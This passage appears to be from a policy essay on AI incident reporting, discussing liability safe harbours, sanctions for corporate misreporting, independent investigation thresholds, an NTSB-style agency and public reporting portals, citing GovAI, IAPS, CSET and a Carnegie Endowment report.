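Fear of liability discourages candour, and companies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, which is a good reason for GovAI's rule on preserving data. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. People may not do what they say in a survey, but aviation offers some support. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and generally doesn't punish honest mistakes.

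A company could abuse a safe harbour by confessing just before a journalist publishes the story, or by reporting a small part of an incident and claiming protection for all of it. The protection should therefore apply to the report and not to the underlying conduct, so that a victim could still sue using other evidence. It should also end if the company leaves out something important. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* pairs safe harbours with legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without those sanctions, a company could gain protection by filing a report too vague to be useful.

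GovAI's call for independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents responds to the limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood. But "sufficiently serious" is another threshold, and a company would have even more reason to dispute whether an incident meets it, because an investigation is a greater burden than a report. Someone other than the company should decide which incidents qualify, and investigating a few randomly chosen incidents below the threshold would mean companies gain less from a low rating.

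CSET has proposed a permanent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The closest US model is probably the NTSB, the transport investigator that examined the Waymo cases. It can't fine anyone or write rules, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to take part. The NTSB also avoids a conflict of interest they see in some regulators, who may discourage reports that would reflect badly on their own work.

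CSET would also let the public report incidents, so that officials don't depend entirely on companies. A public portal alone probably won't be enough, because most complaints about a chatbot will presumably reach its developer first. In a European Commission poll, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 per cent told a government agency. California still has to decide how to triage information about incidents, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment. If the state reads only the reports that developers label as serious, those labels will again determine what happens next.
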